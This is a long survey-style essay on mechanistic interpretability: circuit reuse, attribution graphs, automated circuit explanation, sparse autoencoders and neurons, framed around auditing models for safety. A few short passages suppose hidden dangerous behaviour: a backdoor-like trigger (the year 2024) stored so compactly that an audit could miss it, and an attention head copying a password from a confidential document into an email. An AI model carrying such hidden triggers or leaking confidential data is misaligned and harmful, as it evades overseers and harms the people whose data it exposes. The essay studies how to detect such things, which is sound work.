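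In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found similar heuristics in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, and traced how they connect. For 36 + 59, one path computes the last digit, 5, while others estimate the size of the sum, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if adding 9 and 9 in the last column. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as a graph of heuristics rather than a bag. The description is still long, since even in a smaller model 2,931 features were prominent across the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100.

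*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation survives changes to the format of a task. It examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, far larger than the models in previous circuit studies. The researchers studied how the model, having identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question, produces its letter. Patching in 45 of the model's more than 5,000 components together recovered most of its performance. The most interesting of these were attention heads that attend to the correct letter and copy it. The information these heads used to find the letter fitted into three dimensions, which seemed to represent an item's place in a list.

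If that were the full explanation, neither the choice of letters nor the punctuation between the options would matter. Changing the punctuation made no significant difference. But when Lieberum and colleagues replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the simplified heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla did badly on those questions anyway. The explanation held for some changes but not others, and the researchers had to test each one to find out which.

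Even descriptions of single attention heads can fail on new text. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160m a previous-token head. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested that label on 150 examples of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

Models do reuse some parts, which is evidence against this argument. Lindsey and colleagues found that some of the features Haiku uses for arithmetic also operate in very different texts that require addition. They consider the reuse they detect a lower bound, because their method tends to split one general feature into several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no single feature active on all of them.

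Some of the work of explaining one circuit therefore carries over to others. The enumeration argument can still hold if only part of each explanation is new, but that part must stay large as the list grows. If every additional circuit is 45% new, the auditor saves about half the work on each but still has just as many to explain. If the hundredth circuit is 5% new and the thousandth is 0.5% new, the auditor is in effect learning a limited set of parts. A comparison of four arithmetic operators is too small to show which case holds.

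### What each account costs

Attribution graphs, the method behind the Haiku results, provide some figures for what it costs to explain a commercial model. Building one takes several steps:

1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks from the residual stream, and each feature can contribute to all later layers. The version for Haiku had 30 million features.
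2. They substitute these features for the MLP blocks to get a replacement model. For a smaller model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts.
3. For one particular prompt, they add error terms to make up the difference and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The result now matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum. A feature s contributes its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection from s.
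4. They remove the least influential features and connections. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes in the graph by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%.
5. They group related features by hand, read the graph, and test their reading by changing those features in the original model.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model combined two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

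Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a graph usually takes one to two hours to understand when the method works. Even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Some failures occur because the method holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to particular tokens. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the graph traces the answer "B" to the tokens after the letter B but skips the step in which the model selects the right option. On a malware request written in scrambled text, almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was unexplained error.

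At an hour each, a million graphs would take one person about 500 working years, and each graph explains a single prompt rather than a whole skill. Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on the method for safety audits. They think there is a significant chance that it would miss a dangerous computation, so finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

The obvious response is to have AI agents find the circuits. Much of this work is already automated, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a software library that can run thirteen search algorithms on a user's own data. *MechRL* (2026) points out that most such methods start from scratch on every new behaviour, so finding one circuit doesn't reduce the work of finding the next. It instead trains an agent by reinforcement learning to remove connections from a model while preserving a given behaviour. A single trained agent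 found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and then for others it had not trained on, without a new search for each. This directly challenges the premise about how much work listing circuits takes, although the agent carries over skill at searching rather than knowledge of the model.

Explaining what the parts of a circuit do is harder to automate. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that researchers had already analysed. The agent used about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations were often close to the published ones. But a version that read a fixed set of results in one pass did about as well. Claude had also memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial clues, so agreement with human experts is weak evidence that the agent had worked anything out.

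To avoid this problem, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers whose circuits were known by design. The agents proposed an explanation for each component, tested it by intervening on the network, and revised it if it failed. The best agent assigned 79% of components to the right one of five broad roles, and a different agent correctly described the overall task 83% of the time. No agent scored above 0.59 out of 1 for its detailed descriptions. The stronger agents usually made sensible guesses but often failed to test them properly. In a Llama-3-8B circuit for adding three numbers, the better of two agents explained 8 of 10 components correctly.

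Newer models will probably do better, but errors accumulate quickly over a circuit. If an agent is right about each component 79% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get every component of a ten-component circuit right about once in ten attempts. Making explanations a thousand times cheaper would also only halve the share of behaviour left uncovered if a = 0.1, though it would reduce that share about fivefold if a = 0.24. And the usual search for a circuit starts from a set of examples of some behaviour, so a person or an agent has to think of the behaviour first. Automation therefore weakens the premise about cost much more than it solves the problem of unanticipated behaviour.

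### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott's *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that an auditor probably can't replace the list with a much shorter description of the whole model, because no such description is likely to exist. If a description short enough for a person to grasp could predict what an advanced model does, engineers could presumably use it to build a far smaller model that works just as well, and the original would not have needed its terabytes of weights. A short description must therefore leave something out. It will tend to omit the edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where the risks are.

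Hendrycks and Hiscott support this by pointing out that the Chinchilla study took months of intensive work and produced only a partial explanation, and that Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in 2025 after disappointing results. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule, and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of building up from individual parts.

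The argument is strong against anyone who hopes to summarise a model in a paragraph, which is roughly the standard Hendrycks and Hiscott set. But an auditor doesn't need to hold the whole explanation in mind. Engineers maintain aircraft whose documentation no one could memorise, because they can look up one part at a time and trust that it works as described. The weather comparison also supports a less pessimistic conclusion, because forecasters predict the whole atmosphere from its parts. They divide it into cells much larger than molecules and apply the same equations to each.

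A model that is impossible to compress can also be largely predictable, if much of its size is used to store facts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", they found one path that raises the scores of sports in general and another that connects Jordan to basketball. An auditor could understand how such paths combine without learning every athlete's sport. This reply is weaker for the edge cases, because a dangerous exception may be stored in the same way as a harmless fact. A trigger such as the year 2024 might use no more of the weights than one athlete's sport, and an auditor who skipped the stored details would miss it.

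## Evidence that models reuse the same parts across tasks

Explaining circuits one task at a time is hopeless only if each circuit shares little with the others. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, describe the most pessimistic case, in which a model handles every task differently. Several studies have found quite a few parts that do the same job in more than one task, mostly attention heads. It is harder to tell whether these parts are reusable primitives, because two circuits can share parts without solving their tasks in the same way.

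### Attention heads that serve several tasks

The clearest examples are attention heads that perform simple operations. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of whatever came after it. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head makes "Potter" more likely the next time "Harry" appears. A successor head takes an item from an ordered sequence, such as "11" or "Thursday", and raises the score of the next item. Neither operation depends on the subject of the text. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes induction heads as supporting both the indirect-object task and the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

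We would expect tasks to share parts this simple. Merullo and colleagues asked whether tasks also share larger structures. They first looked for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a bigger version of GPT-2 small, and found nearly the same one. They then studied a task called Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. A worked example at the start shows the model that the answer should be a colour.

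The indirect-object task and Colored Objects both require the model to pick one item from the prompt and copy it, and GPT-2 Medium does this in similar steps. In Colored Objects, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" appears twice. Content-gatherer heads bring information about the pencil to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy the colour. The circuits differ mainly in the middle steps, where inhibition heads steer the movers away from the repeated name in the indirect-object task, while content gatherers steer them towards the right colour in Colored Objects. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads in total, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both.

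Some pairs of tasks overlap less. In the same model, the Greater-Than task depends mostly on MLP blocks. Its circuit has 18 components and shares three of them with the indirect-object circuit and four with the Colored Objects circuit. Three induction heads appear in all three circuits.

Merullo and colleagues also tested whether the shared heads interact the same way in both tasks. GPT-2 Medium always answers Colored Objects with one of the three colours in the question, but it is right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads are active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so don't steer the mover heads to the right one. When the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

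The rise in accuracy is weaker evidence of reuse than the change in the mover heads, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where to point the heads. The negative mover head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, and changing that head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The inhibition and mover heads therefore work together in the same way even in a task where the model does not normally use them together.

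### Reuse across training, model sizes and languages

Developers keep training and updating their models, so an auditor also needs to know whether a part keeps the same function over time. Tigges and colleagues tracked four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. In most of the models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion tokens and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion, regardless of model size. The models learned the tasks that depend on these heads at around the same time or soon after.

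Individual attention heads sometimes changed function during training. In Pythia-160m, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main successor head lost that function near the end of training, just as another head gained it. Performance stayed steady through these changes.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the method had changed along with the heads by measuring how much each step of the indirect-object circuit depended on the heads that are supposed to perform it. For example, they removed the S-Inhibition heads' influence on the name movers and divided the effect on the answer by the effect of removing the influence of all earlier heads. Most of these ratios were above 50%, and none shifted dramatically when heads changed roles. Larger models followed nearly the same steps, although they also used duplicate-token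 heads, which the circuit in Pythia-160m lacked.

An auditor might therefore be able to reuse a description of the steps across versions of a model, but would have to find the heads again for each version. This fits the differences that He and colleagues found between training runs of the same small model. Tigges and colleagues checked whether the steps were stable for only one task, and warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

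There is also evidence that a commercial model reuses features across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their attribution graphs contained many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, along with language-specific features that determined which word the model produced. They could change each of these separately. For example, when they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym, still in the language of the prompt. Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

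The same study found that one of Haiku's features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to work out the year a journal volume was published. These examples are striking because the features serve the same function in text that looks very different. But they come from a fairly small number of prompts, and the method leaves much of the model's computation unexplained.

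### Small models that combine their parts

Researchers who train a small model on an artificial task know which combinations it has seen, so they can test whether it handles new combinations by reusing old parts. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on problems like "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?". The model adds modulo 59, subtracting 59 from any total of 59 or more.

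They left about 30% of possible number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing whenever c stood for 1. They also kept certain variables out of certain positions, so the model might see 14 + b but never b + 14. The trained model solved 99.4% of problems with new number pairs and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions.

It does this with two parts. The attention heads find the number that each variable stands for, and an MLP block adds the two numbers. Let V(a) be what the second attention head passes on when it looks at the number a. The input to the MLP block is then almost exactly

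V(a) + V(b),

whether the problem contained the numbers themselves or variables standing for them. When the researchers ran only this path through the network, it gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. This comes close to the definition of mechanistic compositionality. Someone who understands the lookup and the adder can predict how the model handles combinations that never appeared in training.

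This result depended on the training data. The model had to be trained on at least about a quarter of all pairs of numbers to generalise to the rest, and problems with two variables had to appear at least about a fifth as often as problems with none. Exoo and colleagues analysed a single training run in detail, using a network they had simplified to make it easier to study.

A small transformer can also combine parts, but only within narrow limits. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) gave such a model prompts that define made-up symbols. A prompt might define A as red, B as blue, D as pink, and "B S D" as "pink blue pink". The model has to infer that S means "second argument, first argument, second argument" and then work out that "A S B" is "blue red blue". It correctly answered 94% of problems that combined symbols and functions in ways it had not seen in training.

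Tang and colleagues traced this to attention heads that work in three steps:

1. They convert the example's output into a pattern of positions, so that "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third" in "B S D".
2. They attach the new colours to the positions in the question, so that red goes with the first position and blue with the third.
3. They read off the colours in the order that the pattern gives.

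The circuit has no separate representation of what S means. Probes trained to identify the function from the model's activations did no better than chance. The model copies the pattern from the example each time, which is why it can handle functions it has never seen. When the researchers swapped the position signals for the two arguments, the main output head switched its attention to the other colour, as their account predicts. But accuracy fell only from 94% to 76%, because other heads do similar work.

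The circuit also depends on the function symbol being in the middle. When the symbol came first ("S A B" instead of "A S B"), accuracy dropped to chance. An auditor who tested only the usual order would have seen the model generalise well and could easily have concluded that its ability was broader than it is.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried to build new abilities by combining circuits. They trained a model with 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing strings and found a circuit for each. For example, "repeat" turns A B C into A B C A B C, "reverse" turns it into C B A, and "echo" turns it into A B C C. Each circuit is a list of neuron-level activations to keep, so the union of two circuits keeps every activation in either one.

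Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but their union did so correctly 78% of the time. Other combinations worked less well. The union of the swap and reverse circuits reached 33% on shift, which moves the first item to the end. Adding a circuit could also damage an existing ability. The reverse circuit alone reversed strings with up to 96% accuracy, but its union with the swap circuit reached 45%.

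These results suggest some modularity, but an auditor could not have predicted them from the circuits alone. Some of the gain from combining two circuits may also come from restoring more of the network, since the full model can perform all ten operations. Overlap between circuits did not reliably indicate that they could perform each other's tasks. The reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more than most pairs, yet they did worse on each other's tasks than many circuits that overlapped less.

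### Components that every task needs

Li and Subramani argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that a part shared by some tasks might be one that every task needs, including tasks that have nothing else in common. The shared part would then not be a sign of a shared algorithm, although researchers often take it as one. They tested this with five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

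Patching every part of a model on thousands of prompts would take too long, so the researchers used two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP. Both compare a prompt with an altered version that has a different answer. For each part, they multiply the change in its activation by an estimate of how sensitive the answer is to that change. EAP-IG estimates this sensitivity by averaging it over several points between the two prompts, while RelP uses modified rules to trace it backwards through the network.

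In their main results, the circuit for a single prompt contains the top-scoring 10% of parts. The circuit for a task contains the parts that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. If S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the circuit for prompt i, then

reuse = average over prompts of (number of parts in both S and Cᵢ) / (number of parts in Cᵢ).

The specificity gap measures whether a circuit matters more to its own task than other circuits do:

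gap for task A = drop in accuracy on A after ablating A's circuit − average drop on A after ablating the other tasks' circuits.

Suppose three addition prompts have the circuits {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. The addition circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least two of the three, which are a, b and c. These make up 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the prompts' circuits, so average reuse is 67%. Suppose also that the model normally gets 90% of sums right, and that ablating the addition circuit cuts this to 30%, a drop of 60 points. If ablating the circuits of two other tasks cuts accuracy on addition by 56 and 60 points, the average drop is 58 points, only 2 less than for the addition circuit. The addition circuit then matters for addition, but hardly more than the other circuits do. If the other two drops were 10 and 20 points, the gap would be 45 points.

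The results depended strongly on the size of the parts.

| Part | Method | Median reuse within a task | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Component | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neuron | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neuron | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Prompts for one task mostly use the same components, but ablating another task's circuit reduces performance almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zero gave much the same pattern.

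They repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers hope are better units than neurons. The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and over 90% for components on every task. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. But feature circuits had about a tenth as many parts, and reuse for addition was much higher with features, at 41% compared with 4% for neurons.

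Addition was an exception among components too. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components that both circuits contained and those that only one contained. For this test, they counted only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. On every other task, ablating the shared components reduced accuracy more. For addition, ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. These models therefore seem to have some components used mainly for arithmetic.

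### How much the measurements can show

The gap for components is small partly because MLP blocks are large and each model has few of them. EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has only 26 of these blocks, and its circuit for a single prompt contains 24 components, so any two circuits made up entirely of MLP blocks would share at least 22. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so ablating it would probably disable almost any task. The result is good evidence that whole MLP blocks are too coarse for isolating a task, but much weaker evidence about whether the tasks share smaller parts inside those blocks.

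A task can show low neuron reuse and still rely on a limited set of neurons. Suppose a task relies on 1,000 neurons and each prompt uses a random 100 of them. Each neuron then appears in about a tenth of the prompts' circuits. None reaches the threshold of half, so the measured reuse is zero, even though an auditor who had studied all 1,000 neurons would know every neuron the task can use.

Arithmetic may work somewhat like this. A neuron that responds only to answers in a narrow range, like those Nikankin and colleagues describe, would be missing from most prompts' circuits even though it does a consistent job. To find out whether the model draws on a limited set of neurons, researchers would need to measure how quickly the number of distinct neurons grows as they add prompts. If the number levels off, the auditor has a finite list for that task, but if it keeps growing in proportion to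 the number of prompts, the enumeration argument applies even within a single task.

Ablating the 256 features in the circuit for indirect objects left Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the task at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own most important features instead made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. This could mean that the model has many separate mechanisms, or that it has one mechanism that operates on features for different names, as an adder operates on different numbers. Counting which features recur cannot show which is true.

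The study covers short tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters, so larger models might have circuits that are both consistent and specific. Training can also change how consistent circuits are. In OLMo-2-1B, another small open model, the researchers counted a component as reused only if it appeared in at least 95% of a task's prompts. By this stricter standard, reuse ranged from 44% to 67% across tasks in the first 32 billion tokens of training, but was below 27% on every task for most of the rest. Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of one circuit stayed stable over training, so the same operation may persist while the components that perform it change.

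### Shared algorithms, infrastructure or artefacts

Tasks may share parts because they share an algorithm, because the parts are general infrastructure that all tasks rely on, or they may only appear to share them because the search methods produce misleading circuits. Each explanation is probably true of some parts, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of experiment.

Interventions are much better evidence that models reuse algorithms across tasks than a list of parts that appear in two circuits is. Merullo and colleagues used what they knew about one task to predict how attention heads would respond to a change in another. Lindsey and colleagues moved features between prompts, and the model gave the answers they expected. In the model that Exoo and colleagues trained, numbers and variables reach the same adder in the same form. But these experiments cover only a few operations,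 such as copying, matching and looking things up.

The infrastructure explanation fits most of what Li and Subramani found. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits identified with EAP-IG, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. They suggest that such blocks might store knowledge, convert tokens into a useful form or adjust information about position. Two tasks can depend on the same block for these purposes without sharing an algorithm.

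The other three components were attention heads. One sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which is common among inactive heads. Another attends strongly to the digits in addition, to "true" and "false" in Boolean logic, and to the names in the indirect-object task. The third divides its attention between the start of the text and the rest of the prompt, where it gives more weight to the answer labels in multiple-choice questions. The last two could be useful primitives, but the researchers looked only at where they attend, on 16 prompts per task, and did not establish what information they pass on.

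MLP blocks cannot explain the 78% overlap in GPT-2 Medium, because Merullo and colleagues included only attention heads in those two circuits. The two studies therefore disagree less than they appear to from their headline figures, since one found that related tasks share particular heads and the other found that even unrelated tasks share MLP blocks. Infrastructure could also help an auditor. If every task uses a part in the same way and someone can describe what it does, explaining it once helps with every task. But nobody has described what the 14 shared MLP blocks do for the six tasks, and each block contains thousands of neurons that may do different things.

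There is also good reason to distrust the circuits themselves. The scores that EAP-IG and RelP gave to components were only weakly correlated (0.36 on average). Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts in both divided by the number in at least one. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Changing the search method therefore altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Unless several quite different circuits can explain the same behaviour, at least one of the methods must be missing components that matter or including many that don't.

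This last possibility does occur in small networks. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect circuits for exclusive-or in one tiny network. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, even though the test required the network and the algorithm to respond alike when the researchers changed their intermediate values. A researcher who had started with either algorithm could have found what looked like conclusive support for it.

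The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one explanation. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in just its last few layers. These networks are tiny and unlike language models, whose many abilities may limit the number of alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

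If each of two tasks has many valid circuits, the measured overlap depends on which pair the search finds. The tasks will tend to look alike if the method favours large, generally important components, and different if it returns one arbitrary circuit from many. Bayat Makou and colleagues showed that circuits with low overlap can share a mechanism, and Li and Subramani showed that circuits with high overlap need not have anything specific in common. Overlap is therefore weak evidence for or against reuse. A better test is to describe what a part does in one task, predict what changing it will do in another, and then make the change.

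### What shared parts would give an auditor

Parts that passed this test would save an auditor a lot of work, because an auditor who already knew the heads that match, copy and inhibit could look for them first in a new circuit. Merullo and colleagues did this when they used a circuit from GPT-2 small to understand a different task in GPT-2 Medium. The auditor would still have to check that each part does the same job on the new task, because a label like "previous-token head" can be wrong on other text.

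Knowing which components many tasks share would also help developers predict an intervention's side effects. If a developer removes a dangerous ability by switching off its circuit, and that circuit consists mainly of shared components, the model will lose harmless abilities as well. Li and Subramani note that the same problem may affect methods that edit a single fact by changing a model's weights, but applies less directly to methods that adjust a direction in the model's activations.

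An auditor with a catalogue of a model's parts would still not know when the model uses each one or what it connects to. GPT-2 Medium has the inhibition and mover heads it needs for Colored Objects, so someone who knew only that might have expected it to do well. But it gets half the questions wrong because the inhibition heads do not receive a useful signal. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the content gatherers do not finish identifying the object before the inhibition heads need that information. Whether or not they are right, the failure comes from how the parts are connected, and studying each part separately would not have revealed it.

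The same difficulty applies to dangerous behaviour, which may use only ordinary parts. An attention head that copies a name from a story into an answer could also copy a password from a confidential document into an email. The head does the same job in both cases, so an auditor needs to know what makes it attend to the password, and when. The equivalent rule for the adding model fits in one sentence, but researchers have worked out such rules in language models only for particular tasks. A complete list of a model's parts would not supply the missing rules.

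## Which units could serve as the reusable parts

Researchers must decide what a model's parts are before they can write rules for combining them. Attention heads and MLP blocks are easy to list, but MLP blocks are too coarse to describe briefly. Researchers have therefore studied smaller units, mainly the features that sparse autoencoders learn, individual neurons, and pieces of the model's weights.

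Units must meet three requirements to serve as the reusable parts. Each unit must have a short description, or the explanation will be as long as the model. Each must also keep the same role across contexts, or its description will be wrong in contexts nobody has checked. Together, the units must cover nearly all of the model, because a dangerous behaviour could depend on whatever they leave out.

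A unit can meet one requirement and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a similar point about the word "monosemantic", which researchers use for units with a single meaning. Depending on the researcher, this can mean that the unit responds to a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, or plays one causal role, and the same unit can meet one of these definitions but not another.

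### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Neurons were the first candidate. Early researchers found many neurons in image networks that matched recognisable concepts, but others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The most famous of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, although it is the network's most natural unit of computation.

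The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explored in small artificial networks. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more than d that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions if it tolerates some interference between them. Suppose the activation vector is

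h = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …,

where each fᵢ is a feature's direction (with length 1) and cᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Reading off feature j then gives

fⱼ · h = cⱼ + the sum of cᵢ(fᵢ · fⱼ) over all the other features.

The sum is the interference. If the directions are random, each fᵢ · fⱼ is typically about 1/√d in size, so k other features of strength 1 produce interference of about √(k/d). With 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features, the interference is about 0.1, and the model can still detect whether a feature is present. With 4,000 active features, the interference is about as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

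Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. For example, a model with two neurons could represent two features as directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Each neuron would then respond to both features, even though the model has as many dimensions as features.

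### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. The features these autoencoders learn often have short, sensible labels, so they meet the first requirement fairly well. But the sparsity penalty can make the features less reusable.

Suppose a model represents colour and shape separately, with red and square as two directions at right angles, so that a red square is the sum of the two. An autoencoder with one feature for red and one for square must activate both at strength 1, which adds a penalty of 2λ to the training objective. A single feature for red squares, pointing halfway between them, must activate at strength √2, for a penalty of only 1.41λ. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the more specific feature if the dictionary has room for it. With ten colours and ten shapes, the autoencoder could replace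 20 reusable features with 100 specific ones, and the explanation would look like a lookup table even though the model is compositional.

This is an example of feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with transcoders, the relatives of autoencoders used to build Haiku's attribution graphs. When the dictionary grew from about 4,000 features to 32,000, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion, and a further check indicated that the extra ones were mostly fragments of old features. An auditor therefore has no canonical set of features to learn, because how finely the features divide the model's concepts depends largely on the dictionary size that the researcher picked.

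*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a related failing, absorption, alongside splitting. A feature for words that begin with S might stay inactive on "snake" because a feature for snakes already carries that information, and training favours using one feature over two. The general feature then has exceptions that aren't in its label. Similarly, a feature that seems to track lying could be inactive for one kind of lie.

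Autoencoders do worst on the third requirement. To measure what they leave out, researchers replace a model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and check how much worse the model predicts text. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into the residual stream usually made a model no better than one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder inserted at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with about 10% of its compute.

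Many papers reported much better figures because they gave the rise in loss, a measure of how far off the predictions are, on a linear scale. Bushnaq points out that lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.5 is much harder than lowering it from 5.0 to 4.5, so an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features and raise the loss only slightly. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that autoencoders may still be useful tools. That seems right for an auditor who wants to find some trace of a concept, but a compositional account also has to cover what the autoencoder misses.

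### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons have a poor reputation partly because earlier comparisons with autoencoders measured them at the output of the MLP block, where the matrix W₂ has already mixed them together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller on a subject–verb agreement task, where Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". When they also used a better method to estimate each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. Circuits of autoencoder features were no sparser than circuits of neurons.

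In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. The essay covers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which Cammarata calls its two poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's 2023 study of a much smaller model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

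Cammarata thinks that many of a neuron's apparently unrelated jobs have a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, nearly every neuron in that layer became easy to interpret. If the network had been mixing concepts because it had too few neurons, the new architecture should not have helped this much.

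The 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and warns against putting much weight on the number. The improvement in InceptionV1 also means that an auditor can't assume neurons will be clean, because a change of architecture could make them messy again. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, another early image network, neurons gave worse explanations than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

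*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) followed the essay with more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides each MLP block into many small networks, called experts, and uses a router to choose a few of them for each token. Dropping the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. The researchers then grouped the situations in which each neuron matters by what the neuron computes there. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, although a neuron for Colorado had a rare second use for tornadoes.

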